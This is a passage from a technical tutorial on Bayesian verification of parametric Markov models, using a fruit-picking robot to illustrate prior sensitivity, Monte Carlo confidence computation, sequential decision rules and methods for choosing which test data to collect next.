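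They then consider every prior that agrees with the uniform one on just three probabilities: that the failure probability is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Under the worst of these priors, the assessor needs 46,861 demands. This prior puts 99.99% of its weight on a failure probability of roughly one in 4,200. Nobody believes this, but it is consistent with the three probabilities. A single failure raises the total to 9,229 under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one. If the assessor can state probabilities for only two ranges, then after one failure no amount of successful testing is enough.

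The usual reply is to report the range of confidence over a set of priors that informed people might hold. For the robot, this range is 0.61 to 0.94, and its width shows how much the verdict depends on the prior. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, all three priors would give a confidence above 0.999.

Assessors of critical software often report only the worst value, as Salako and Muhammad do. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise looks for the most conservative result among all priors that fit the available evidence. This protects against overconfidence in the claim being assessed. But the worst prior for one claim may not be conservative for another, so an engineer can't reuse a single "conservative prior" for every requirement.

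Using a set of priors still requires somebody to decide which priors belong in it. If the set contains every conceivable prior, the range runs from 0 to 1 whatever the data, and if it contains only priors that the developers like, the range will be reassuringly narrow. The engineer should therefore support the set's limits with evidence, such as bench tests or records from an earlier model, and choose the set before seeing the verdict. Someone who accepts no prior needs a different kind of guarantee, which a later section covers.

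## Computing the confidence and deciding

For the robot's 38 missions, the confidence integral combines the posteriors Beta(39, 3) for a and Beta(34, 6) for q with the feasible set:

confidence = ∫∫ p(a | D) · p(q | D) da dq, over all pairs with a ≥ 4/(3q + 2)

Numerical integration gives a confidence of 0.832. This differs from the probability that the next mission succeeds, which is the posterior mean of the success probability, about 0.85.

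### Sampling from the posterior

With two parameters, a program can add up the integral on a fine grid. With ten parameters the grid would be far too large, so Polgreen and colleagues use Monte Carlo integration:

1. Draw a value for every parameter from the posterior.
2. Check whether the drawn values, taken together, lie in the feasible set.
3. Repeat N times and divide the number of hits by N.

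For the robot, a draw counts as a hit if a(3q + 2) is at least 4. The draw a = 0.93, q = 0.85 is a hit because it gives 4.23, while a = 0.88, q = 0.82 is a miss because it gives 3.92.

The standard error of the result is √(C(1 − C)/N), where C is the confidence and N is the number of draws. At C = 0.83, that is 0.012 for 1,000 draws and 0.004 for 10,000. The error doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, which is the main advantage of sampling over a grid.

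A bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 guarantees the accuracy of the estimate whatever C is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) states it as N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where N is the number of draws, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with probability 95% takes 18,445 draws. The standard error formula suggests that about 5,400 would be enough for the robot. The bound requires more because it also has to cover the worst case, C = 0.5.

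These errors come only from the computer's random draws. A million draws would bring the estimate very close to the integral's value, 0.832, but would add no evidence about the robot.

The second step, the membership check, can take most of the time. If synthesis produced a formula, the program evaluates it once per draw. If synthesis produced boxes, the program looks up the box that contains the draw.

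A third option is to skip synthesis and simulate the model at each drawn value. Molyneux and colleagues compared this with synthesis in their epidemic study. Drawing 100 parameter values and simulating 1,000 epidemics for each took about 13 minutes, while synthesis for the whole parameter space took 52. The two approaches agreed, but 100 draws leave a standard error of up to 0.05, and the simulations would have to be repeated after every update of the posterior.

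The standard error formula also assumes independent draws. Molyneux and colleagues used slice sampling, in which each draw depends on the one before, so their 10,000 draws contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. They also replaced the posterior with a normal distribution in which the two rates are uncorrelated. If the data mainly determine the ratio of the rates, the real posterior would be a narrow diagonal ridge, and the normal distribution could assign too much probability to values outside it.

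### Multiplying confidences

Polgreen and colleagues (2017) write that the integral is equivalent to finding the confidence that each parameter is in its own feasible set and "taking the product of all the parameter confidence values". This is true only if the parameters are independent and the feasible set is a box. The robot's feasible set is not a box, because the lowest acceptable a depends on q.

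The mistake can be large. If a is at least 0.8, the robot is acceptable for some value of q, and if q is at least 2/3, it is acceptable for some value of a. These two ranges have posterior probabilities of 0.993 and 0.997, and multiplying them gives 0.99 instead of the correct 0.83. The product is too high because it includes pairs such as a = 0.85, q = 0.75, where each value would be acceptable with a suitable value of the other, but the mission succeeds only 71% of the time.

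The posterior probability of a box inside the feasible set never exceeds the confidence. For a ≥ 0.91 and q ≥ 0.8, the product of the two posterior probabilities is about 0.60, which is a valid but loose lower bound.

The integral in the 2017 paper is correct, and so is the sampling method if the program checks all the drawn values together. The paper's main experiment could not have revealed the problem, because it set the two parameters equal and the feasible set was the interval from 0.369 to 0.75.

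Synthesis returns many accepting boxes that don't overlap. The posterior probability of each box is a product of differences between values of the Beta distribution function. Adding up these products gives the total posterior probability of the accepting boxes without random sampling.

### Undecided boxes

When synthesis leaves some boxes undecided, the confidence becomes an interval. Its lower end is the posterior weight of the accepting boxes, and its upper end is one minus the weight of the rejecting boxes. The results for the two grids over the robot's parameter space from the earlier section are as follows.

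| Side of each box | Undecided share of the square | Undecided share of the posterior | Confidence lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 81% | 0.15 and 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 0.80 and 0.86 |

The coarse grid is almost useless because the robot's likely parameter values are close to the boundary of the feasible set, where the undecided boxes are. The posterior probability of the undecided boxes is therefore a better stopping criterion for computing the confidence than their volume.

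Sampling can close the gap without more synthesis, because each draw is a single parameter value that an ordinary model checker can decide. With the fine grid, about 650 of 10,000 draws fall into undecided boxes. The program has to run an ordinary check for each of these and can look up the rest.

### Testing whole missions instead

An engineer could ignore the model and treat the 38 missions as 38 trials, of which 33 succeeded. With a uniform prior on the success probability, the posterior is Beta(34, 6), and this probability exceeds 0.8 with posterior probability 0.82, close to the result from the model. The posterior for q is also Beta(34, 6), but only because 33 of 38 picks happened to succeed as well.

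The two figures also start from very different prior confidences (0.036 with the model and 0.20 without it), so it is fairer to compare how precisely each method estimates the success probability. The posterior standard deviation is 0.050 with the model and 0.056 without it, so the pass-or-fail test would need roughly 30% more missions to be equally precise. Part of the difference arises because the pass-or-fail count depends on how often the robot happened to retry, whereas the model fixes the retry probability at one half.

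The gain is small because the robot's missions are short and all of them finished. Most missions have one positioning attempt and one pick, so the outcome already contains most of the information in the trace. Unfinished runs would increase the gain, and so would bench tests of the gripper, which the pass-or-fail test can't use.

The model helps most when the event of interest is rare but the events that combine to cause it are common. Suppose a vehicle has three sensors, each of which misses an obstacle 1% of the time, and it crashes only if all three miss. If the misses are independent, it crashes once in a million encounters on average. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most two in a million, a pass-or-fail test with a uniform prior needs about 1.5 million encounters without a crash. The model requires estimating only the three miss rates. After 10,000 encounters each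 sensor has missed about 100 times, which determines the product of the rates to within about 17% (one standard deviation), easily precise enough to show that the crash rate is below the limit.

All of that saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If fog blinds all three sensors in one encounter out of a thousand, the model's estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand. The 10,000 encounters would be enough to reveal the error, but only if somebody looked for simultaneous misses.

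*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports a related gain. It starts from methods that already estimate each transition probability separately, then tightens the statistical bounds and uses the model's structure to skip transitions that cannot affect the property. This reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest reductions are not typical. The same principle applies to the Bayesian method, which needs no data for a parameter that the property doesn't depend on.

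### The 2016 comparison

Polgreen and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2016 on a four-state Markov chain. The property required the chain to reach one particular state before another with probability above 0.5, which is true exactly when the unknown parameter θ is above 0.5. They simulated chains with nine values of θ from 0.3 to 0.7 and recorded between 100 and 200,000 transitions, in traces of 10 or 100 steps. Both approaches used the same traces and started from uniform priors.

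The baseline was the first half of the method in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013), which checks whether each trace satisfies the property and updates a Beta distribution over the proportion that do. Polgreen and colleagues left out the second half, a hypothesis test, so that the baseline would produce a confidence, as their own method does. They measured error as the mean squared difference between each method's confidence and the truth, which is 1 if θ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

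The model-based confidence had a smaller error than the baseline and varied less between runs at every θ except 0.5, where the two were about equal. It needed about a tenth as much data. With more than 2,000 transitions, its error was smaller than the numerical error of the Monte Carlo integration, which the baseline did not achieve even with 200,000.

The design of the experiment favoured the model in two ways. The baseline discarded unfinished traces, and it got only one result from each finished trace. The chain reaches a verdict after about 2.4 to 4.3 steps on average, so the baseline ignores nearly all the transitions in a trace of 100 steps. With 1,000 transitions in traces of 100, it has ten results. Restarting the system after each verdict would have produced about 230 to 410 results from the same number of transitions. The baseline probably did better with short traces when θ was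 above 0.55 because they gave it more results, even after it discarded the unfinished ones.

The comparison is realistic for systems that an engineer can restart. But it covers a tiny chain with a single parameter that the traces visit constantly, so we should not expect a tenfold saving in general. For the robot, the saving is about a quarter.

### Accept, reject or keep sampling

A simple decision rule has two thresholds. The engineer accepts the system if the confidence reaches, say, 0.95, rejects it if the confidence falls to 0.05, and otherwise records more traces. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) uses a similar rule for simulated runs, stopping once enough posterior weight lies on one side of the required probability. The confidence for the robot is 0.83, so with these thresholds the engineer needs to record more missions.

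The thresholds should depend on how bad each mistake is. If approving an unfit robot is nine times as bad as rejecting a fit one, approval has the lower expected loss when the confidence is above 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. At 0.83, approving now makes sense only if a wrong approval is less than about five times as bad as a wrong rejection. This comparison leaves out waiting for more data, which is often the best option when missions are cheap.

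Zuliani and colleagues use the **Bayes factor** instead of the confidence. This is the odds that the property holds given the data, divided by the odds before seeing the data. Their algorithm accepts the property if this ratio rises above a threshold T, rejects it if the ratio falls below 1/T, and otherwise draws another trace.

The Bayes factor can make a weak conclusion look strong. For the robot's 38 missions, it is about 18 in the pass-or-fail test and about 130 with the model, although the confidence is nearly the same (0.82 and 0.83). The model-based factor is larger because the prior probability that the robot meets the requirement was much lower with the model. With a threshold of T = 100, the engineer would accept the robot based on the model, despite a one-in-six chance that it fails the requirement.

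Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 1/T, whatever the prior. This is compatible with the one-in-six chance because their bound applies separately to fit robots and to unfit robots. At T = 100, at most 1% of unfit robots would ever pass, but under the uniform prior 96% of all robots are unfit, so a sizeable share of those that pass are unfit. The 1% is an average over the prior, and robots that just miss the requirement pass far more often. The confidence accounts for the starting odds, so it is the better basis for the decision if the engineer believes the prior.

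Their main experiment shows how the amount of data needed depends on the distance to the bound. The system was a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine with random sensor faults. A run succeeded if the fuel flow never stayed at zero for a full second within 100 seconds. They tested two required probabilities, with T = 1,000, at four settings of the fault rates.

| Estimated probability of success | Runs needed, bound 0.9 | Runs needed, bound 0.99 |
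|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 8 (reject) | 2 (reject) |
| 0.85 | 710 (reject) | 8 (reject) |
| 0.98 | 44 (accept) | 1,626 (reject) |
| 0.997 | 44 (accept) | 239 (accept) |

For the robot too, halving the distance between the success probability and the bound roughly quadruples the data needed. If the true values are a = 0.95 and q = 0.8, the success probability is 0.84, and it takes about 170 missions before the confidence is as likely as not to exceed 0.95. If q is 0.75 instead, the success probability is 0.81, and reaching that point takes about 4,100 missions.

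### On the boundary

At a = 0.95 and q = 0.737, the robot succeeds with probability exactly 0.8. Polgreen and colleagues explain that the posterior should then peak on the boundary, with half its weight on either side, giving a confidence of 0.5. This is right on average, but a single data set can give a very different figure. The posterior peaks at the estimated values, which differ from the true ones by about as much as the posterior is wide. More data shrink this error and the posterior's width by the same factor.

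Shi and Yin (2018) show in *P-value* that, for large samples, the posterior probability that a quantity lies below a bound matches the p-value of the corresponding one-sided test. When the true value is exactly on the bound, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and therefore so is the confidence. About one in ten engineers who test such a robot will get a confidence above 0.9, and another one in ten will get a confidence below 0.1, whether they run 380 missions or 38,000.

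When the true parameter value is near the boundary of the feasible set, more data can temporarily increase the error. In their 2017 study, Polgreen and colleagues used a feasible set from 0.369 to 0.75 and a true value of 0.4, and found a larger error with traces of 10 steps than with traces of 2. More data narrows the posterior, so a small error in the estimate can move most of its weight across the boundary.

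Another difficulty with the keep-sampling rule is that each look at the data is another opportunity to reach a verdict by chance. *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, a paper on clinical trials, explains that the posterior needs no correction for repeated looks, but that decisions based on it can still produce more false positives. Suppose an engineer uses thresholds of 0.975 and 0.025 on a robot that is exactly on the boundary, so that neither verdict is meaningful. The probability of a verdict is 5% with one look and about 19% with ten equally spaced looks, and with unlimited looks a verdict is certain eventually.

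*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the usual remedy of choosing the thresholds so that the chance of ever crossing them at the boundary is fixed. For ten looks, thresholds of about 0.995 and 0.005 bring that chance back to 5%. An engineer who trusts the prior doesn't need this correction, because among all the robots that the prior describes, at least 97.5% of those accepted at a confidence of 0.975 meet the requirement, however often the engineer looked. The correction protects against a prior that puts too little weight near the boundary.

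It also helps to decide in advance which differences matter. Few farms would care whether a robot succeeds in 79.9% or 80.1% of its missions. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) studies rules with a **region of practical equivalence**, a range around the bound that counts as equal to it. These rules give a verdict only if the posterior's 95% interval is entirely inside or entirely outside this range.

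In simulations of a fair coin, with a region from 0.45 to 0.55, stopping at the first verdict wrongly declared the coin unfair about 6% of the time. Stopping as soon as the interval was narrower than 0.08 avoided these errors but left 62% of the experiments without a verdict. Kazin's rule stops only when the interval is narrow and there is a verdict. It left 2% undecided, produced no false positives and needed a median of 5% more data than stopping on width alone.

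For a robot exactly on the boundary, it takes about 270 missions to narrow the interval for the success probability to a width of 0.08. With a region from 0.75 to 0.85, the engineer could soon after conclude that the robot is practically at the required level, which the plain confidence can never show. The farm should decide before the first mission whether 0.75 is close enough to 0.8. If it isn't, the engineer can follow Molyneux and colleagues, who suggest responding to a middling probability by collecting more data or proposing a different model. For a robot this close to the boundary, improving the gripper may be cheaper than either.

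## Choosing which data to collect next

After 38 missions the confidence in the robot is 0.83. If a farm requires 0.9, the engineer needs more data and can either send the robot on more missions or keep it on a test bench to repeat only the positioning or only the pick. In their conference slides, Polgreen and colleagues point out that traces without unknown transitions are useless, and that knowing some parameters helps more than knowing others. Their 2017 method quantifies this difference.

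### Predicted confidence gain

The method predicts how an action would change the confidence.

1. Take the expected value of each parameter under the current posterior. For the robot, these are a = 0.929 and q = 0.85.
2. Work out the expected counts. One more positioning attempt adds 0.929 successes and 0.071 failures.
3. Add these fractional counts to the posterior, so that Beta(39, 3) becomes Beta(39.929, 3.071).
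4. Integrate this predicted posterior over the feasible set. The result is the **predicted confidence**.
5. Compute the **predicted confidence gain**, which is |0.5 − predicted confidence| − |0.5 − current confidence|.

The gain uses the distance from 0.5 because the system either satisfies the property or doesn't, so the ideal confidence is 1 or 0.

To plan a whole trace, Polgreen and colleagues consider every memoryless strategy (one that always picks the same action in the same state). For each strategy, they calculate the average counts that a trace of the planned length would produce, and use these to calculate the gain. The engineer runs the strategy with the largest gain, records a batch of traces, updates the posterior and repeats the calculation until reaching the data limit.

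We can do this by hand for the robot. The feasible set is a(3q + 2) ≥ 4, and under the posterior the left side has mean 4.225 and variance 0.056, of which about 0.032 comes from a and 0.024 from q. If we treat the left side as normally distributed, it is at least 4 with probability 0.83, as before. Updating on expected counts leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance. Forty bench tests of positioning would cut the part due to a from 0.032 to 0.017, and forty picks would cut the part due to q from 0.024 to 0.012.

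| New data | Positioning attempts | Picks | Predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 40 bench tests of picking | 0 | 40 | 0.86 |
| 40 bench tests of positioning | 40 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 24 tests of positioning, 16 of picking | 24 | 16 | 0.88 |
| 40 missions, giving up after a failed pick | 40 | 37 | 0.91 |

Testing positioning is slightly better because parameter a contributes more of the variance. Mixing the two kinds of test is better still, since each further test of the same parameter adds less than the last. Forty missions give the most because nearly every mission tests both parameters, so a bench test is worthwhile only if it costs much less than a mission. An operator who always retries would collect 16% more attempts of both kinds in the same forty missions, which would raise the predicted confidence by slightly less than 0.01.

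### Why the best plan is out of reach

Dynamic programming, the standard way to plan in decision processes, works backwards from the end and requires a fixed reward for each action in each state. But the tenth observation of a parameter increases confidence less than the first, so a reward based on confidence gain depends on everything the engineer has already observed.

Making the counts part of the state restores the usual form, but the number of possible sets of counts grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 40 tests remaining, there are 12,341 possible sets for two parameters and about 10¹⁵ for ten.

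Polgreen and colleagues therefore restrict the search to memoryless strategies and evaluate them one at a time. This rules out sensible plans such as retrying until you have seen five second picks and then stopping. The search also gets slow quickly, because two actions in each of ten states already make 1,024 strategies, and each evaluation takes one matrix multiplication per step of the trace.

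They also describe a faster shortcut, which freezes the posterior for the length of the trace. Every state and action then has a fixed gain, and dynamic programming works again, with a discount on later rewards so that loops don't produce infinite totals. Their example is a small decision process with two unknown parameters, which have the same prior and matter equally for the property. The initial state offers three actions:

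- The action α₁ leads to a trace with only one unknown transition.
- The action α₂ leads to a trace that gives information about both parameters.
- The action α₃ leads to a trace that gives information about θ₁ alone.

Intuitively, α₂ is the best choice. But if the posterior is held fixed, a second observation of θ₁ appears to be as valuable as a first observation of θ₂, so α₂ and α₃ tie and the program may select either. The full calculation updates the expected counts along the trace and selects α₂.

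The same shortcut would lead the robot's engineer to a worse plan. At the current posterior, one positioning test gains about 0.0016 and one pick about 0.0013. If those gains stayed constant, putting all forty tests into positioning would be best, with a total gain of 0.064. The predicted gain from that plan is actually 0.039, compared with 0.047 for the 24–16 split.

### The 2017 experiment

Polgreen and colleagues tested the full calculation on a small simulated decision process that must reach a state labelled "complete" with probability at least 0.5. The feasible interval for θ₁ is [0.369, 0.75]. The requirement sets only the lower end. The upper end is the largest value θ₁ can take, because one transition has probability 1 − θ₁ − 1/4, which would be negative above 0.75.

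The experiment compared three ways of collecting data: a strategy synthesised to have the largest predicted gain, one memoryless strategy drawn at random, and a fresh random action at every step. Each method got ten traces, of either 2 or 10 steps, and all three used the same Bayesian update. The synthesised strategy had the smallest error over most of the range. At a true value of 0.7, its confidence also approached 1 faster than that of the other two.

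Close to 0.369, however, a narrower posterior can put most of its weight on the wrong side, as the previous section explained. This affects the synthesised strategy more than random choice, because the former collects the most informative data and so narrows the posterior fastest.

Trace length had little effect on the error when the total number of transitions was fixed at 40. Two traces of 20 steps, four of 10, five of 8 and eight of 5 gave similar errors.

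The comparison is a fairly weak test of the selection rule. Only θ₁ affects the property, so a good strategy just has to find the transitions that involve θ₁. It doesn't have to divide its effort between two parameters that both matter, as the robot engineer does. Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. A simple rule such as "go wherever the relevant parameter has the fewest observations" might have done as well as the selection rule.

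### Planning with memory

Wijesuriya and Abate (2019), in *Bayes-Adaptive Planning for Data-Efficient Verification of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, addressed the restriction to memoryless strategies. They make the counts part of the state but avoid enumerating the states. Instead, their program simulates traces from the current state and learns an approximate value for each action while simulating. Similar counts share features in the approximation, so the program can estimate values for situations it has never simulated. The engineer follows the resulting strategy for one batch, updates the posterior and plans again. They also fixed a weakness in the 2017 definitions by using the highest probability over strategies when the property sets an upper bound on the probability.

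Their method had a lower error than the 2017 method on both the 2017 model and a model of a room with a fan. The largest test model, with 4,112 states, was a protocol in which two processes flip coins until they agree. On this model, the 2017 method ran out of memory and timed out after an hour, while the new method clearly did better than random choice with ten traces of ten steps. They estimate that statistical model checking would need traces of 1,000 steps or more on a model like that.

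On the fan model, they also gave the traces to a statistical model checker, which does not use the parameters. It converged faster on the traces from the new strategy than on the others, so the strategy helped even a method it wasn't designed for. The error near the boundary remained high.

### Expected counts are not outcomes

Both papers compute the gain from expected counts, and this is a more serious problem than the choice of planner.

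By Bayes' rule, the engineer's confidence after an experiment, averaged over the possible results, equals the confidence before it. If the average were higher, the engineer should already be more confident. So no experiment can be expected to raise confidence in the robot from 0.83 to 0.87. The 0.87 comes from holding the estimates fixed while the posterior narrows around them, which amounts to assuming that the conclusion the engineer currently favours is correct. This method always predicts higher confidence when the estimates lie well inside the feasible set and lower confidence when they lie well outside it.

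The table shows what forty positioning tests could really do.

| Failures in 40 tests | Probability | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 51% | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| 3 or 4 | 28% | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| 5 or 6 | 13% | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 7 or more | 7% | about 0.5 or less |

The predicted 0.87 is roughly what happens with three failures, the expected number. The average over all the rows is 0.83.

The plug-in calculation can be badly wrong even for a single test. Suppose a gripper must succeed at least half the time and the engineer starts from a uniform prior, so the confidence that it meets this requirement is 0.5. The expected counts from one test are half a success and half a failure. These give a symmetric posterior, so the predicted confidence is still 0.5 and the predicted gain is 0. In fact, a success would raise the confidence to 0.75 and a failure would lower it to 0.25, so either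 result would move it 0.25 away from 0.5.

The solution is to compute the confidence's distance from 0.5 for each possible outcome and then average these distances. In the one-step case, this gives the correct gain of 0.25. Unlike the plug-in gain, the averaged gain is never negative. For example, with the interval from the 2017 experiment and a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the initial confidence is 0.381 and the predicted confidence after one observation of θ₁ is 0.469. The predicted confidence is closer to 0.5, so the plug-in gain is −0.088, and an action that reveals nothing would score higher with a gain of 0. The plug-in gain becomes positive only from four expected observations onwards, so evaluating larger batches hides the problem here.

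An engineer who had to choose the more probable verdict now would be wrong with probability 0.5 minus the distance from 0.5. The averaged gain is therefore the expected fall in the probability of a wrong verdict. For the robot, forty positioning tests lower this probability by a little over 0.01 on average, and forty picks by about 0.005. These gains are much smaller than the plug-in gains of 0.04 and 0.03, but positioning still comes out ahead, and by a larger ratio.

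This measure also has a flaw, because it gives zero to any experiment that cannot change the verdict. A single positioning test would take the robot's confidence to 0.84 or to about 0.71. Both are above 0.5, so the averaged gain is exactly 0, although a hundred such tests would be valuable. One easy fix is to evaluate whole batches of tests. Another is to replace the distance with C(1 − C), where C is the confidence, which falls on average after any test that could change the confidence.

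If the farm has a fixed confidence threshold, it may be simplest to compare how likely each kind of data is to raise the confidence above it. Forty positioning tests have about a 51% chance of raising it above 0.9, compared with about 35% for forty picks.

This needs little extra machinery. The engineer draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates the planned tests with them, updates the posterior on the simulated counts, computes the confidence and repeats. *Scalable and Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Based on Monte-Carlo Tree Search* also draws whole models from the current beliefs, which makes near-optimal planning tractable because it avoids applying Bayes' rule at every branch of the search.

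Wijesuriya and Abate already simulate traces by sampling transitions, and use expected counts only for the reward at each step. If the reward also used the sampled counts, the rewards along a trace would add up to the final distance from 0.5 minus the initial one, and averaging over simulations would give the correct gain.

### Sensitivity to the sample size

Another approach uses the computed bound, rather than the posterior, to choose which data to collect. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, give the example of a vehicle that delivers a package across a grid with five types of terrain. On each type, the vehicle has an unknown probability of slipping and staying where it is. The expected number of steps is 21.62 with the true probabilities, but 25.51 with the estimates from the available samples. The engineers must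 decide which terrain to sample next.

Which terrain to sample next depends on how many samples each terrain already has, as well as on how much its slipping probability affects the travel time. Terrain v₄ has the largest effect but already has 60 samples. To account for both, Badings and colleagues put an interval around each estimate, compute an upper bound on the travel time from the worst values in the intervals, and differentiate this bound with respect to the number of samples for each terrain.

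| Terrain | Estimated slip probability | Samples | Effect of the probability on travel time | Change in the bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| v₂ | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| v₃ | 0.63 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| v₄ | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| v₅ | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

One more sample of v₁ lowers the bound about forty times as much as one more sample of v₄. We can reconstruct this difference from the crossing times and the interval widths. A cell with slip probability p takes 1/(1 − p) steps to cross on average, and the effects in the table imply that the route crosses four cells of v₁ and five of v₄. The half-width of the 90% interval is √(ln 20 / 2N) for N samples, which is 0.35 for v₁ and 0.16 for v₄.

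Two factors favour v₁. Its interval shrinks about eleven times as fast per extra sample, because the rate depends on N to the power 3/2. The worst value in its interval is also a slip probability of 0.85, against 0.69 for v₄, and travel time rises more steeply as that probability approaches 1. Multiplying these factors reproduces the −2.74 and the −0.07.

Terrain v₃ scores zero because the route never touches it. A rule that always samples the widest interval would eventually spend effort there anyway.

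Badings and colleagues tried their rule on a larger grid with 100 terrain types and on a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Every parameter started with 100 samples, and in each round one parameter received 25 more (250 for the drone). They compared the rule with three others, which sampled the parameter with the widest interval, sampled uniformly, or weighted each interval's width by how often the system was expected to visit the parameter. The derivative-based rule approached the true value fastest in both models. It relies on engineers being able to sample any parameter on demand, which is possible on a test bench but harder in the field, where the vehicle has to drive to the terrain first.

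Once the bound is available, a linear program can find the parameter with the largest effect without computing the effects of all the others. For a model with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, this took about 3.5 seconds, compared with an extrapolated 160 seconds for all the derivatives and 340 for the bound itself.

Like the 2017 method, this rule holds the estimates fixed and calculates the effect of a narrower interval. Fixing the estimates does less harm here because the aim is to tighten the bound, not to predict the verdict. But if the upper bound already meets the requirement, the engineer doesn't need a tighter one. No terrain is then worth sampling, and the derivative can't show this.

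### When tests have different costs

Bench tests rarely use the same resources, since a pick uses up fruit and a positioning attempt only takes time. Alasmari and colleagues built testing costs into their VERACITY tool, which verifies several requirements at once and decides how much to test each component. It uses confidence intervals instead of a posterior, but the selection rule would work with either.

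No rule for choosing the next test can guarantee the least testing overall. Suppose a system calls service A and then service B, and the probability that both calls succeed must be at least 0.9. If A never works and B nearly always does, it is best to test only A, because a few calls are enough to show that the requirement is not met. If B never works and A nearly always does, it is best to test only B. Nobody knows which case applies before testing, so the realistic aim is to do better on average than spreading the tests evenly.

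VERACITY spends its budget in rounds. In each round it does the following.

1. It drops every requirement that the data have already shown to hold.
2. If the bound of some open requirement is very close to the end of the interval beyond which the requirement fails, VERACITY concentrates on the requirement most likely to fail. One proven violation ends the whole verification.
3. Otherwise it keeps all the open requirements and gives more weight to those with a wide interval and a bound near its middle.
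4. For each component, it multiplies that weight by the sensitivity of the requirement, meaning the sum of the absolute derivatives of the formula with respect to the component's parameters. It adds the results over the requirements.
5. It divides the round's budget in proportion to these scores, and divides each share by the cost of one test.

In the main example, a tele-assistance system, calling the alarm service costs twice as much as calling either of the other two services. With simulated services, VERACITY confirmed all three requirements at a cost of 55,000, compared with 125,000 for even splitting.

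That is one favourable case. The wider evaluation used 33 random scenarios for this system and 30 for an online shop, all with simulated test results. The figures below are for random test costs between 1 and 5.

| System | Confidence level | Scenarios in which VERACITY was cheaper | Median extra cost of even splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| tele-assistance | 90% | 82% | 33% |
| tele-assistance | 95% | 76% | 42% |
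| tele-assistance | 99% | 97% | 335% |
| online shop | 90% | 70% | 16% |
| online shop | 95% | 77% | 26% |
| online shop | 99% | 73% | 38% |

The savings are largest at high confidence levels, where testing costs the most. VERACITY's losses were usually small and came mostly in scenarios where an even split was already close to ideal. Rounds of up to 10,000 made little difference to the total testing cost, while rounds of 80,000 raised it by about a quarter because they left too few chances to adapt. The only drawback of very small rounds was extra computing time.

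The robot has a single requirement, so the weight in step 3 cancels and only the sensitivities remain. At the observed frequencies, the derivative of the success probability is 0.99 for a and 0.57 for q. With equal costs and a budget of 40, VERACITY would run 25 positioning tests and 14 picks, close to the 24–16 split that minimises the variance.

This agreement is partly luck, because the rule ignores how much the engineer already knows about each parameter. If the log held 4,000 positioning attempts instead of 40, VERACITY would still allocate nearly two thirds of the budget to positioning, although the estimate of a would already be very precise. It would make the v₄ mistake in the grid world for the same reason. Alasmari and colleagues say they may add the remaining uncertainty as a factor.

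Costs also affect the rule fairly strongly. If a pick costs three times as much as a positioning attempt, VERACITY would still choose four picks, whereas minimising the variance narrowly favours spending the whole budget on positioning. The two allocations differ by less than 0.01 in predicted confidence, so for a model this small a rough rule does nearly as well as an exact one.

### Cheaper sensitivities and shared parameters

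Two papers from 2026 improve parts of these rules, though neither proposes a way to choose data. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) estimates sensitivities from simulated runs, without building the full list of states or solving equations for all of them. For each run, the program adds up the derivatives of the log-probabilities of the steps and multiplies the sum by the run's reward. It then averages the results over many runs.

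For the robot, the reward is 1 for a successful mission and 0 otherwise. Each successful positioning has probability a and contributes 1/a to the score. At a = 0.95 and q = 0.8, a successful mission scores 1/0.95 with one positioning attempt and 2/0.95 with two, while a failed mission scores 0. The average score is 0.977, which equals the derivative of the robot's formula.

Gall and colleagues use these derivatives to optimise a system's parameters. VERACITY needs the same derivatives, but gets them by differentiating a formula that may be too large to compute. Sampling avoids this formula but gives noisy estimates. The noise matters less for dividing a test budget than for reaching a final verdict, because a rough ranking of the parameters is enough to divide the budget.

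Schnitzer and colleagues extract more information from a fixed set of data. In their Mars-rover model, the success frequency at one position constrains the weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities there. Success frequencies at two positions with different weights constrain each reliability, and these constraints also apply at positions the rover has never visited.

If an engineer can still choose where the rover collects data, it doesn't have to sample every position. It should sample those where the weights differ most. Two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, one favouring each channel, are enough to estimate both reliabilities, whereas two with nearly equal weights would mostly measure the same sum twice.

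## Getting a guarantee that does not depend on a prior

After 38 missions, the confidence in the robot is 0.83 under a uniform prior and 0.61 under a sceptical one. A buyer who accepts neither prior can't use either figure, but can ask for a procedure that is rarely wrong whatever the true values of a and q.

### Two statements that sound alike

"Given this prior and these data, the property holds with probability 0.95" is a statement about one robot that combines the data with what the engineer believed beforehand, so it is only as reliable as the prior. A **coverage guarantee**, such as "this procedure errs in at most 5% of uses", bounds the error rate over all the data sets that the robot could have produced, and the bound must hold for every possible a and q.

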